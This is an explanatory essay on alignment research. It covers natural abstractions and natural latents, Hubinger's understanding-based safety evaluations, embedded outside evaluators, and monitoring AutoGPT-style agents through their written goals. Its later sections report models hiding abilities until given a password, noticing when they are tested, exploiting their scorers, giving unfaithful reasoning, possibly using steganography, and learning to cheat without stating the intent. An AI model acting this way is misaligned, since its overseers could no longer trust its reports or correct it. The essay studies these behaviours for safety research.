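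The proof starts from the fact that I(M₁;Mₙ) cannot increase as n grows, because each step can lose information about M₁ but cannot add any. It also cannot fall below zero, so it approaches a limit. Far enough along the chain, each step must therefore lose almost no information about M₁. The loss at one step equals I(M₁;Mₙ|Mₙ₊₁), the information Mₙ still provides about M₁ once Mₙ₊₁ is known. When this is close to zero, Mₙ and Mₙ₊₁ lead to nearly the same probabilities for M₁, so the summaries at the two steps are nearly equal.

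Suppose M₁ is a pair of random bits, and each step copies the first bit exactly but flips the second with probability 0.1. After n steps the second bit is wrong with probability (1 − 0.8ⁿ)/2. It carries 0.53 bits of information about its original value after one step and about 0.008 after ten. The pair's total information about M₁ therefore falls from 2 bits toward 1, which is the information preserved by the first bit.

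Wentworth summarised the theorem by saying that information is either perfectly conserved or completely lost in the long run, and that only quantities exactly equal in two parts of a system can conserve it perfectly. Chan, Lang and Jenner thought the theorem was much narrower than that summary. Even in the two-bit example, the probabilities for the second bit change slightly at every step, so the summaries at neighbouring steps are never exactly equal. The theorem also does not imply that the surviving summary is short, since a chain that copies a million bits perfectly satisfies it.

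### Two definitions of redundant information

The summary also depends on how someone arranges the world into a chain. Wentworth then looked for definitions that need only a set of variables X₁, …, Xₙ and their joint probabilities.

One definition of redundant information uses repeated resampling, in which a randomly chosen variable gets a new value drawn from its distribution given all the others. If each variable is the state of one patch of the gear, the other patches still determine the speed, so the redrawn patch has the same speed as before but different atomic motion. After many repetitions, the original atomic detail is gone but the speed remains. The amount of redundant information is I(X⁰;X∞), the mutual information between the original values and the values after the process has run indefinitely. This includes anything stored in as few as two places, so in practice one would redraw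 several variables at a time.

The other definition uses a latent variable, a quantity that nobody observes directly but that helps to explain the observations. For example, once someone knows how a die is biased, its earlier rolls don't help them predict later ones. A minimal latent makes all the Xs independent in this way, and any other variable that does so contains all the information the minimal latent has about the Xs. The variables other than X₁ also make the set independent, because only X₁ is left to vary. They must therefore contain that information, so redrawing X₁ cannot destroy it. The same argument applies to X₂ and the rest, which suggests that a minimal latent holds only redundant information.

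The post contained two formal proofs, Chan's of the Telephone Theorem and Lang's of the generalised Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem. Lang's theorem says roughly that if a short summary captures all the information a large, sparsely connected system carries about its underlying parameters, most of the system follows a mathematically convenient type of distribution. Wentworth had hoped to apply this to redundant information, but he told the critics that his proof was wrong and that the claim itself had an 80% chance of being false. The arguments linking redundant information to minimal latents and to the Telephone Theorem were still sketches.

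### The critique and Wentworth's replies

Wentworth had described the core theory as "80% nailed down". The critics thought important parts were missing, and in the comments Wentworth accepted more of their points than he disputed.

One missing part was an account of how minds encode their abstractions. Mutual information measures what someone could infer in principle, however hard the inference is. Some cryptographic functions are easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse but lose no information, so by this measure the output is as informative as the input. Two minds could have the same information about trees without either being able to translate the other's concept. Wentworth agreed completely and said this had been his main project for the past month. A later reviewer of the post added that the agenda should study which abstractions a mind can learn from limited data and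 computing power.

The theorems also described what happens at infinite distance, whereas most useful concepts have a limited range. A gear's speed, the agenda's standard example, matters to someone standing a few feet away, but noise wipes out information about it long before it could matter in another galaxy. Taken literally, the infinite limit would discard the gear's speed. Wentworth accepted this too, and admitted that finite cases had been harder than he expected. He gave this as one reason for leaving his proofs rough, since he did not want to formalise a version he expected to replace.

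No theorem showed that different minds converge on the same abstractions, that abstractions form a discrete set, or that redundant information is small compared with the system it describes. Wentworth had called a claim about small summaries "basically proven", but he now said he had been overexcited because he had assumed, based on physics, that a system would conserve only a few quantities.

Wentworth regarded the hypothesis as mainly empirical and had built the theory to test it, but almost two years after he announced the project, there had been no major test. He replied that he ran experiments when he would learn something from them, and that he was trying to find the right answers quickly rather than make them defensible. He had tried a few experiments. An attempt to compute abstractions in the Game of Life, a simple simulated world, basically failed, and another on an image-generating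 network went well, but he had not written up either. His reply is weak because nobody else can learn from unpublished experiments. The critics also doubted that other people would do the work he left undone. He had said in one post that he was "hoping a mathematician comes along to clean it up later", but no mathematician had done so.

Wentworth resisted the critique most on the choice of variables. Suppose two particles are on a line. Their centre is at +10 or −10 and the gap between them, the first position minus the second, is +1 or −1, independently and with equal chances. The first particle is then at 10.5, 9.5, −9.5 or −10.5, each with probability 1/4, so its position has 2 bits of entropy. It also fixes the second particle's position. If the first is at 10.5, for example, the second must be at 9.5. The two positions therefore share 2 bits, which is all the information in the system,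 and resampling one at a time never changes them. The centre and the gap describe the same particles equally well, and physicists use both kinds of description. But the centre and the gap share no information, so resampling them one at a time erases everything.

Wentworth answered that some descriptions of the world are better than others. Because things interact locally, he thought it made sense to divide the world into small patches of space and time rather than use variables that blend distant patches. He argued that the choice of variables within a patch would not matter as long as one redraws small groups of variables together. For the two particles, this means redrawing both at once, which leaves nothing redundant under either description. One critic remained doubtful, because physicists may reasonably describe a large number of particles by their centre of mass and their distances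 from it, which mixes variables from everywhere. The size of the group also matters, and Wentworth had discussed it only for systems with infinitely many variables.

### Soares's review

Nate Soares, who had pursued the same idea independently and wanted it to succeed, reviewed Wentworth's work on 28 March. He explained the idea with a box of gas. Someone with nearly perfect knowledge of the gas and enough computing power could predict the velocity of particle 57 a long time from now. Anyone who knows substantially less, however intelligent, can do no better than a standard distribution that depends on the average energy. Even a superintelligence with that limited knowledge would need the concept of energy or something equivalent. The hope is that concepts such as trees and windows are at least somewhat like energy in this respect.

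Soares thought Wentworth's intuitions were good but that he claimed too much for his technical results. The theorem Soares examined most closely applied only to infinitely many variables. He constructed an example in which the infinite case was not the limit of the finite ones, and asked what anyone could learn from such a theorem about windows, since there are only finitely many of them. Physicists often use equations that work as finite approximations but misbehave at infinity, whereas Wentworth's theorem worked at infinity but had no interesting implications for finite cases. Soares also thought Wentworth's mathematics assumed that complicated systems have short summaries, when the main puzzle was why they so often do. Wentworth had conceded this gap in their conversations. In a comment on the review, he added that those conversations took place more than a year earlier, when he was most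 optimistic about how widely his mathematics applied.

Soares still favoured the research, but he guessed that a definition loose enough to include windows would also include a great many other abstractions, and that a mind's architecture, training and objectives would determine which of them it noticed. If so, an AI system might be able to learn every human concept and still do most of its thinking using other concepts.

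### The posts of April and May

A week later, in *Why Are Maximum Entropy Distributions So Ubiquitous?*, Wentworth (2023) made an argument much like the one about the gas. A maximum entropy distribution is the most uncertain one that fits a given set of constraints. In a chaotic system, a slight uncertainty about the starting state grows until only conserved quantities such as energy are still predictable. An alien or a superintelligence with different initial beliefs should therefore end up with roughly the same forecast as a person.

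Wentworth raised the problem of variables himself, noting that another mind might approximate the system differently. He replied that instruments generally measure the leading digits of a quantity more easily than the later ones, which pushes observers towards similar approximations. In the comments, Jeffrey Heninger pointed out that the gravitational-wave detector LIGO is an exception, because it measures minute changes in the difference between its two arms' lengths without measuring how many wavelengths long either arm is. Wentworth's argument also dealt mainly with information lost over time. He listed loss across space, which matters more for the gear, as an open problem.

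His "Lightcone Theorem" of 15 May was a response to the trouble with infinity. It applies to a network of variables in which each interacts directly only with its neighbours. A resampling process starts from a state X⁰, drawn from the network's distribution, and runs for T steps, never redrawing two neighbours in the same step. According to the theorem, the final values of any groups of variables at least 2T links apart are exactly independent given X⁰. An influence can travel only one link per step, so no new random draw can affect two groups that far apart within T steps, and anything they have in common must come from X⁰.

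This result is exact and needs no infinite limit, but X⁰ is as large as the system and contains a lot of detail that doesn't belong in a summary. One commenter objected that the theorem only lets people ignore information that could never have been relevant. Wentworth replied that the resampling discards much more than that, and that the next step was to remove the same information from X⁰. He had not worked out how to approximate what remained or represent it efficiently.

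The next day, Wentworth offered money for help with a related problem in *$500 Bounty/Prize Problem* (2023). He argued that different minds never have exactly the same data, so it should be possible to estimate a natural abstraction when some inputs are missing. For example, an observer who is missing a tenth of a thousand random bits can usually still guess their majority value, but an observer who is missing even one bit has no idea whether the number of ones is odd or even. The prize was for working out which functions a speaker should use to communicate with a listener who sees only part of each example. A reader solved the case in which the listener sees a very large number of examples, and Wentworth judged this good enough for at least some of the money.

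### Natural latents

By December 2023, according to the list of posts on LessWrong's *Natural Abstraction* page, Wentworth's work had moved to natural latents, which combine the two earlier definitions. A variable Λ is a natural latent over two observations X₁ and X₂ if X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ and each observation alone determines Λ at least approximately, so that H(Λ|X₁) and H(Λ|X₂) are both close to zero. Temperature is the standard example. In a gas at equilibrium, either of two distant chunks is enough to determine the temperature, and someone who knows the temperature learns nothing more about one chunk from the detailed state of the other.

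In *Natural Latents* (2025), Wentworth and Lorell consider two minds, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different latent variables. The observations are independent given either mind's latent. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be sure her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent, meaning that X₁ and X₂ each determine it. If they do, Bob's latent must determine it too, because his latent accounts for everything X₁ and X₂ share. Conversely, Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, so Alice can have this guarantee only if each of them determines hers.

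This clearly improves on the theory of March 2023, because it concerns two minds and still holds approximately when its conditions hold approximately. It does not show that minds will learn natural latents, and some sets of observations have none worth learning. Alice and Bob must also agree beforehand on how to divide the world into X₁ and X₂. The two particles therefore remain a problem, since their positions have a natural latent of 2 bits, while their centre and gap have only a trivial one. The objection about encoding also still applies, because a function can exist but be practically impossible to compute.

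Wentworth and Lorell also used a weaker definition, which they called stochastic. Under it, any two of Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent given the third, but the observations need not determine Λ. Researchers can test for this fairly easily in data. They conjectured that wherever a stochastic natural latent exists, one that the observations nearly determine exists too. In August 2025 they announced a proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, where ∃ means "there exists", but one step was invalid and they could not repair it. *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* describes counterexamples to a proof step and further failed attempts, although the numerical evidence suggested that the conjecture was true. A new proof followed on 11 August 2026.

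### Whether models converge

The critics thought that ordinary interpretability research was already making progress on universality without Wentworth's theory. The evidence they collected was mixed. Different image-recognition networks often develop similar circuits, and language models of many sizes have induction heads. AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, developed concepts that human players use. But Li and colleagues found in 2015 that some features appear in one network and not in another. In 2023, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda found that networks trained on the same mathematical task learned different representations in different orders, even with the same architecture and data order.

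More evidence of convergence came later. Wentworth and Lorell cite the success of merging parts of different networks, and a 2024 study in which Huh and colleagues compared which items different models represent as similar. More capable language models matched vision models more closely, though the score reached only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. In 2026 Gröger, Wen and Brbić found that making networks wider or deeper can raise such scores by itself. After they corrected for this, most of the convergence in overall structure disappeared, but models still matched to a significant extent in which items they represent as close neighbours.

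Even strong agreement between today's models would leave the larger claim uncertain, because developers train most of them on text, photographs and code that people made. That alone may explain why they contain human-readable concepts, such as the one for weddings that Turner's team used to steer GPT-2-XL. AlphaZero is better evidence because it had no human games to copy, but chess is a very small domain with fixed rules and pieces.

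One of the three critics later reviewed their post and had the impression that people were discussing natural abstractions much less than in 2023. The reviewer guessed that this was partly because Wentworth was writing less about them and no longer mentored junior researchers through the training programme MATS, and partly because people were more excited about newer subjects, such as evaluations and methods for controlling untrusted models. The reviewer stood by the criticisms but was unsure how useful the post had been. It was meant partly for newcomers who were too optimistic about Wentworth's progress, and there now seemed to be fewer of them.

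## Hubinger's understanding-based evaluations and the posts on AutoGPT agents

Even if a network's concepts resemble people's, as Wentworth hoped, researchers still have to find out what goals the network uses them to pursue. In spring 2023, researchers proposed two ways to do this. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wanted developers to demonstrate that they understood the models they had trained. Others noticed that AutoGPT and similar programs kept their goals and plans in English, and hoped that people could read these to check what a program was aiming at.

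### Why Hubinger distrusted tests of behaviour

OpenAI released GPT-4 with a system card, a report on the model's safety testing. The card described how the Alignment Research Center (ARC) tested whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help. This was a behavioural evaluation, which judges a model by its outputs alone. In *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations*, Hubinger (2023) approved of such tests for measuring capabilities but doubted that they could eventually establish alignment.

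If testers suspect that a model is only pretending to be bad at writing malware, they can fine-tune it, or train it further, on that task. Training adjusts the model to improve its answers, so a hidden ability should come out unless the model can interfere with its own training. Hubinger thought such interference would take very advanced skills. Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues tested a version of this in 2024 by training models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often brought the ability back.

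Testers can't expose a hidden aim in the same way. A deceptively aligned model already gives the answers that training rewards, so training has nothing to correct. One commenter pointed out that testers also have no known correct answers to check alignment against, though they can usually tell whether code works.

Hubinger concluded that checking for deception might be harder than avoiding it. A tester has to outwit a capable adversary, which a developer can avoid by finding a training method that never produces deceptive models. He feared that governments and companies would nevertheless define safety as passing outside behavioural tests, done without access to a model's internals or to earlier versions saved during training. A company that passed would then have little reason to work on deception.

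The argument does not show that deceptive models are likely, and someone who thinks they are very unlikely will see less need for a new standard. Hubinger also wanted to keep behavioural tests, because they might catch the first deceptive model while it was still bad at deceiving, and researchers could then study it.

### What would count as understanding

Hubinger proposed testing the developer's understanding of "what sort of model they got and why they got it". The more capable a model proved in behavioural tests, the more its developer would have to explain. He expected the public to find this reasonable, since other industries do not normally sell powerful products they do not understand.

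Nobody knew how a developer could prove this. Hubinger set two requirements for a solution. It should not depend on any one method, so a developer could use mechanistic interpretability or an argument about how training shapes a model. It should also require enough understanding to catch dangerous failures, and he was not sure that anyone had yet understood any model that well. Turner's team, for example, could redirect the mouse by editing a single activation but still could not fully explain where it went, even though its network was tiny.

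Hubinger considered three existing techniques and found them all insufficient. In causal scrubbing, a researcher states which parts of a network produce a behaviour, then replaces the activations that supposedly don't matter with activations from other inputs. If the behaviour survives, the explanation has left out nothing important, but it may include far too much. Someone who claims that the entire network matters passes perfectly without explaining anything, because there is nothing to replace. Causal scrubbing also accepts only one kind of explanation. Hubinger later added that it measures average performance over a chosen set of inputs, so a good result could hide a rare disaster.

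A commenter replied that Redwood Research, which developed causal scrubbing, was working on the first of these problems. Its researchers were searching for explanations automatically and penalising larger ones, which discourages explanations that call every part of the model important. They also let an adversary bring back parts that an explanation had called unimportant, and the explanation failed if this changed the model's predictions much. The commenter said that the approach did not address every concern.

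In an auditing game, one team typically trains a model with a hidden flaw and another team tries to find the flaw. Hubinger thought this was a good test of interpretability tools because it shows whether they can tell many different models apart. It is a much weaker test of whether a company understands the particular model it is about to release.

The remaining technique was prediction, in which developers forecast how their model would behave on new inputs. This is appealing because whether a model will turn on its overseers is also a question about its behaviour on new inputs. Hubinger saw no reason to assume that developers who could predict behaviour on ordinary inputs could also predict this. A model might behave well until it saw the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody knew how to factor, so no tester could show it those factors in advance. Developers could also forecast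 well without understanding much about their model, by studying web text or by training a similar model and watching what it did.

In June 2023 another researcher proposed a strict version of this test, in which developers would have to predict a model's next-token probabilities without running it. A commenter pointed out that developers could cheat by training the model to be very stupid unless the prompt starts with a secret string, much as Volkswagen's cars ran cleanly only during emissions tests. After an exchange with Hubinger, the researcher stopped claiming that passing the test would be sufficient for releasing a model.

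Hubinger suggested two other partial tests in the comments. In one, outsiders would find a fault and the developer would have to fix it solely by removing training data. A developer can suppress flattery, for example, by adding examples of good behaviour without knowing what caused the flattery, but removing the right data requires knowing the cause. One reader objected that retraining a leading model this way would be too expensive. Hubinger agreed and said he was looking for anything concrete, however impractical.

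The other idea was to require companies to explain, after each failure, exactly why it had occurred. A company that could explain every past failure might understand enough to prevent a catastrophic one. Hubinger acknowledged that this works only if AI develops slowly enough for the early failures to be survivable.

### Audits and outside assessors since 2023

Behavioural tests have since become less reliable, even for models with no long-standing plan to deceive, because models can often tell when they are being tested. Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported that the model sometimes said it was being tested. When researchers suppressed internal representations related to this recognition, some kinds of misaligned behaviour became more common. This method, which is related to Turner's steering vectors, revealed misaligned behaviour that the model's ordinary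 test results had partly concealed.

Auditing games also became more ambitious. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, using interpretability, searches of the training data and questioning of the model. The fourth could only talk to the model, and failed. This supports Hubinger's worry about audits without access to a model's internals, but it doesn't answer his objection to auditing games, because the researchers had planted the fault and so knew there was one to find.

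By 2026 some evaluators wanted much more than access to a finished model. Apollo Research, which Hobbhahn had announced in 2023, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the worst risks arise while a company is still using a model internally, and that safety also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures. It also cautioned against relying on tests of the final version, partly because models can be aware that they are being evaluated.

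Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, which grew out of the ARC group that had tested GPT-4, was getting access similar to an employee's. The aim was to narrow the gap between what the company and evaluators know about the company's systems. According to Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, the company could not veto METR's conclusions but could require METR to remove confidential information.

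That exception soon mattered. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, although METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk. When a British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, Pip White replied on Anthropic's behalf in a letter, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026). White declined to hand over the full report, but acknowledged that this made it hard for others to verify METR's work.

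OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, named Apollo, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire as assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of on-site work to judge how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception and similar behaviour. Six people from Apollo will spend four months at the company and will be allowed to explain publicly what limited their work. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but thought the scheme fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

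All this goes well beyond the outside testing that Hubinger feared would become the standard. It still differs from his proposal, because an assessor can have full access to a company that does not understand its own model. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) comes closest, proposing that developers make specific claims about safety that outsiders then try to verify or falsify. If a developer claims to know what a model is aiming at, somebody still has to decide what evidence would be enough, which was Hubinger's problem too.

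### How AutoGPT worked

The game designer Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT, an early language-model agent, in the spring of 2023, and it soon became the most popular project on GitHub. As Mowshowitz (2023) explained in *On AutoGPT*, it used GPT-4 to create tasks, put them in order and carry them out, with plug-ins for browsing the internet and a memory outside the model.

Suppose a user asks such a program to compare the best-selling waterproof headphones. The program sends this goal to the model, which writes a list of subtasks: find sales figures, read reviews, compare prices and write a summary. The program calls the model again with the first subtask, and the model outputs a command to search the web. The program runs the search and stores the result. It then sends the model the goal, the result and the remaining subtasks, and the model writes a revised list. If the sales figures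 are four years old, the model may put "find newer figures" at the top. The loop continues until the model marks the goal complete or the user stops the program.

None of this changes the language model. GPT-4 on its own answered a prompt and stopped, and the surrounding program supplied the memory and persistence.

Early agents rarely got far. Mowshowitz found that they became distracted, went in circles and left work half-finished, and that most of the favourable reports concerned market research and other tasks that GPT-4 could nearly do alone. Part of the difficulty is that the chance of failure grows with each step. If each step succeeds 95% of the time and errors are independent, 20 steps all succeed with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. At 99% per step the figure is 82%, so a modest improvement in the model can make a large difference to the agent. Real errors are not independent.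 An agent may notice and repair a mistake, but it may also store a false fact and rely on it in every later step.

Mowshowitz nevertheless thought it was good that people were already building agents, because they would certainly do so eventually. If they waited until models were far more capable, which he called an "agent overhang", the first agents might be dangerous immediately. Weak agents would give people warnings and time to correct mistakes. He predicted that AutoGPT would remain overhyped in the short term, and that useful agents would do narrow tasks at first and improve a great deal with the next generation of models. He also expected serious trouble from prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads, such as an email, contains instructions that hijack it.

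Sarah Constantin had argued that programs like AutoGPT were not the kind of agent to worry about, because a dangerous agent would need a model of cause and effect, and goals that stayed the same when its way of describing the world changed. Constantin did not expect either in the 2020s. Mowshowitz replied that years of tinkering with the program around the language model could probably give these agents goals as stable as a person's. He also said that the commercial rewards for trying would be enormous, and he was clearly right about that.

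### Goals in English

Seth Herd (2023) posted *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* on LessWrong in April, shortly after AutoGPT appeared, and described himself as suddenly unsure of everything in alignment. He found the news alarming for capabilities because people had built these agents in days, but he thought parts of alignment might be much easier than most researchers had supposed. A user gives an agent its goal in English, and the agent also reasons about it in English, so people can read its plans without decoding activations.

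Three posts on the Alignment Forum examined the same hope that Mowshowitz had written about in his newsletter. The earliest, Fabien Roger's *The Translucent Thoughts Hypotheses and Their Implications* (2023), came out on 9 March, before GPT-4. Roger argued that a language model can do only a limited amount of step-by-step computation in one forward pass, roughly one step per layer. He expected models to have fewer than 2,000 layers before 2030, and thought that a plan to defeat humanity would take more steps than that. Writing text gets around the limit, because the model can read what it has written and continue from there. Even if only one token in ten is useful, 4,000 tokens allow 400 times as many steps as a single pass, but a model that had to plan this way would leave a written record.

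Roger put the chance that his hypotheses were right at about 20% if AI could automate all cognitive work before 2030. He also warned that a readable record might be incomplete, because models could learn steganography (hiding information in ordinary-looking text) if it let them do more thinking in fewer words. He suggested altering a model's text before passing it on, to limit how much the model could hide.

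In May, Paul Colognese's *Aligned AI via monitoring objectives in AutoGPT-like systems* (2023) applied similar reasoning to the whole program. An agent pursuing a goal in the world has to act, see what happened and adjust, so information about the goal must pass from one model call to the next. An overseer can read everything that passes between calls. Monitoring fails if the text obscures the goal, either because a deceptive model hides it or because training has made the messages shorter and less readable. Colognese suspected that these programs would stay competitive only if developers trained the entire system to perform better, which could cause the second problem.

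*Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, by Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, was the most optimistic of the posts. They recalled an experiment in which researchers wanted a simulated robot to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. The robot learned to flip the red brick over instead of stacking it. They argued that someone could tell a language agent to put the red brick on the blue one, and the model's common sense would rule out flipping it.

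Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini applied this to Joseph Carlsmith's argument for an AI catastrophe, which he had split into six propositions, each with a probability. From the last four (0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95), they calculated a roughly 10% chance that people will disastrously lose control of advanced AI if someone builds it. They then divided two of these numbers by ten and another by two, which gave 0.05%. Milder reductions gave 1.9%. The precision is misleading because all three reductions depend heavily on the same assumption, that an agent really pursues the goal written in its files. If that is wrong, most of the improvement disappears together. In the forum abstract, they wrote that agents have desires and beliefs, but in the version for the journal *AI & Society*, they wrote that agents "function as though they have" them.

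### What reading the goals cannot settle

A goal may be easy to read and still be terrible. Within days, somebody told a copy of AutoGPT to destroy humanity and named it ChaosGPT. It wasn't capable enough to do any harm, but Herd inferred that stopping more capable versions would eventually require strong global monitoring, including an end to private encryption. Kirk-Giannini later replied to Yum, who had argued that making AI systems easier to align makes them easier to misuse. Kirk-Giannini shared many of Yum's concerns, but pointed out that the original claim covered only catastrophes in which people lose control of an AI system. Mowshowitz also worried about well-meaning users who ask for coffee at eight every morning "no matter what".

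Herd admitted that goals might not stay fixed. An agent could misinterpret its original goal or lose sight of it while pursuing a subgoal, and an agent that kept learning would change over time. For instance, the agent comparing headphones might spend all day collecting reviews because its latest task list no longer mentioned a summary. An overseer could see this problem in the text.

Reasoning that does not match the computation behind it is harder to deal with. Turpin and colleagues had shown in 2023 that a hint in the prompt could sway GPT-3.5 and an early Claude, and that the models could then justify their answers without mentioning the hint. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini replied that agents would not receive biased prompts, and reported that they had failed to reproduce the effect with GPT-4. The first reply was weak even then, since an agent that browses the web reads whatever other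 people have put there. Tests of newer models weakened the second. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues gave reasoning models hints and found that, when the hints affected the answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned them 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini had also argued that the model inside an agent could hardly pursue secret aims, because nobody told it that its outputs controlled an agent. Developers now train models specifically to act as agents, so that premise is out of date. Writing a goal in English also does not ensure that the model adopts it. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the organisation's earlier work with OpenAI showed that models can increasingly favour their grader's preferences over the user's instructions as reinforcement learning continues.

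Herd reviewed his post after the first reasoning models appeared, and was no longer sure that agents had changed alignment research. Progress had been slower than he expected. Models needed special training to reason well step by step, because people seldom write down all their reasoning, and agents struggled to read web pages until they could process images. He still expected agents to be the first dangerous general AI systems. He now thought their main advantage was that developers train language models to follow instructions as intended, whereas his original claim was about their readable thoughts.

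Agents have improved greatly since then, and AI companies now use them in their own research. According to White's letter, METR found that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that using AI in research and development accounts for most of the acceleration.

The written reasoning of these newer agents is useful to overseers, but they cannot treat it as a full account. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that a second model caught far more cheating on programming tasks when it could read an agent's reasoning as well as its actions. When they penalised the agent for reasoning about cheating, it eventually learned to cheat without writing down its intention. This is close to what Colognese and Roger had feared, except that the pressure came from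 an attempt to improve the agent's behaviour.

Companies have also begun to let outsiders read their models' reasoning. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' unedited reasoning. Apollo's team is to investigate at OpenAI, among other questions, whether that reasoning would reveal an agent working against its developers.
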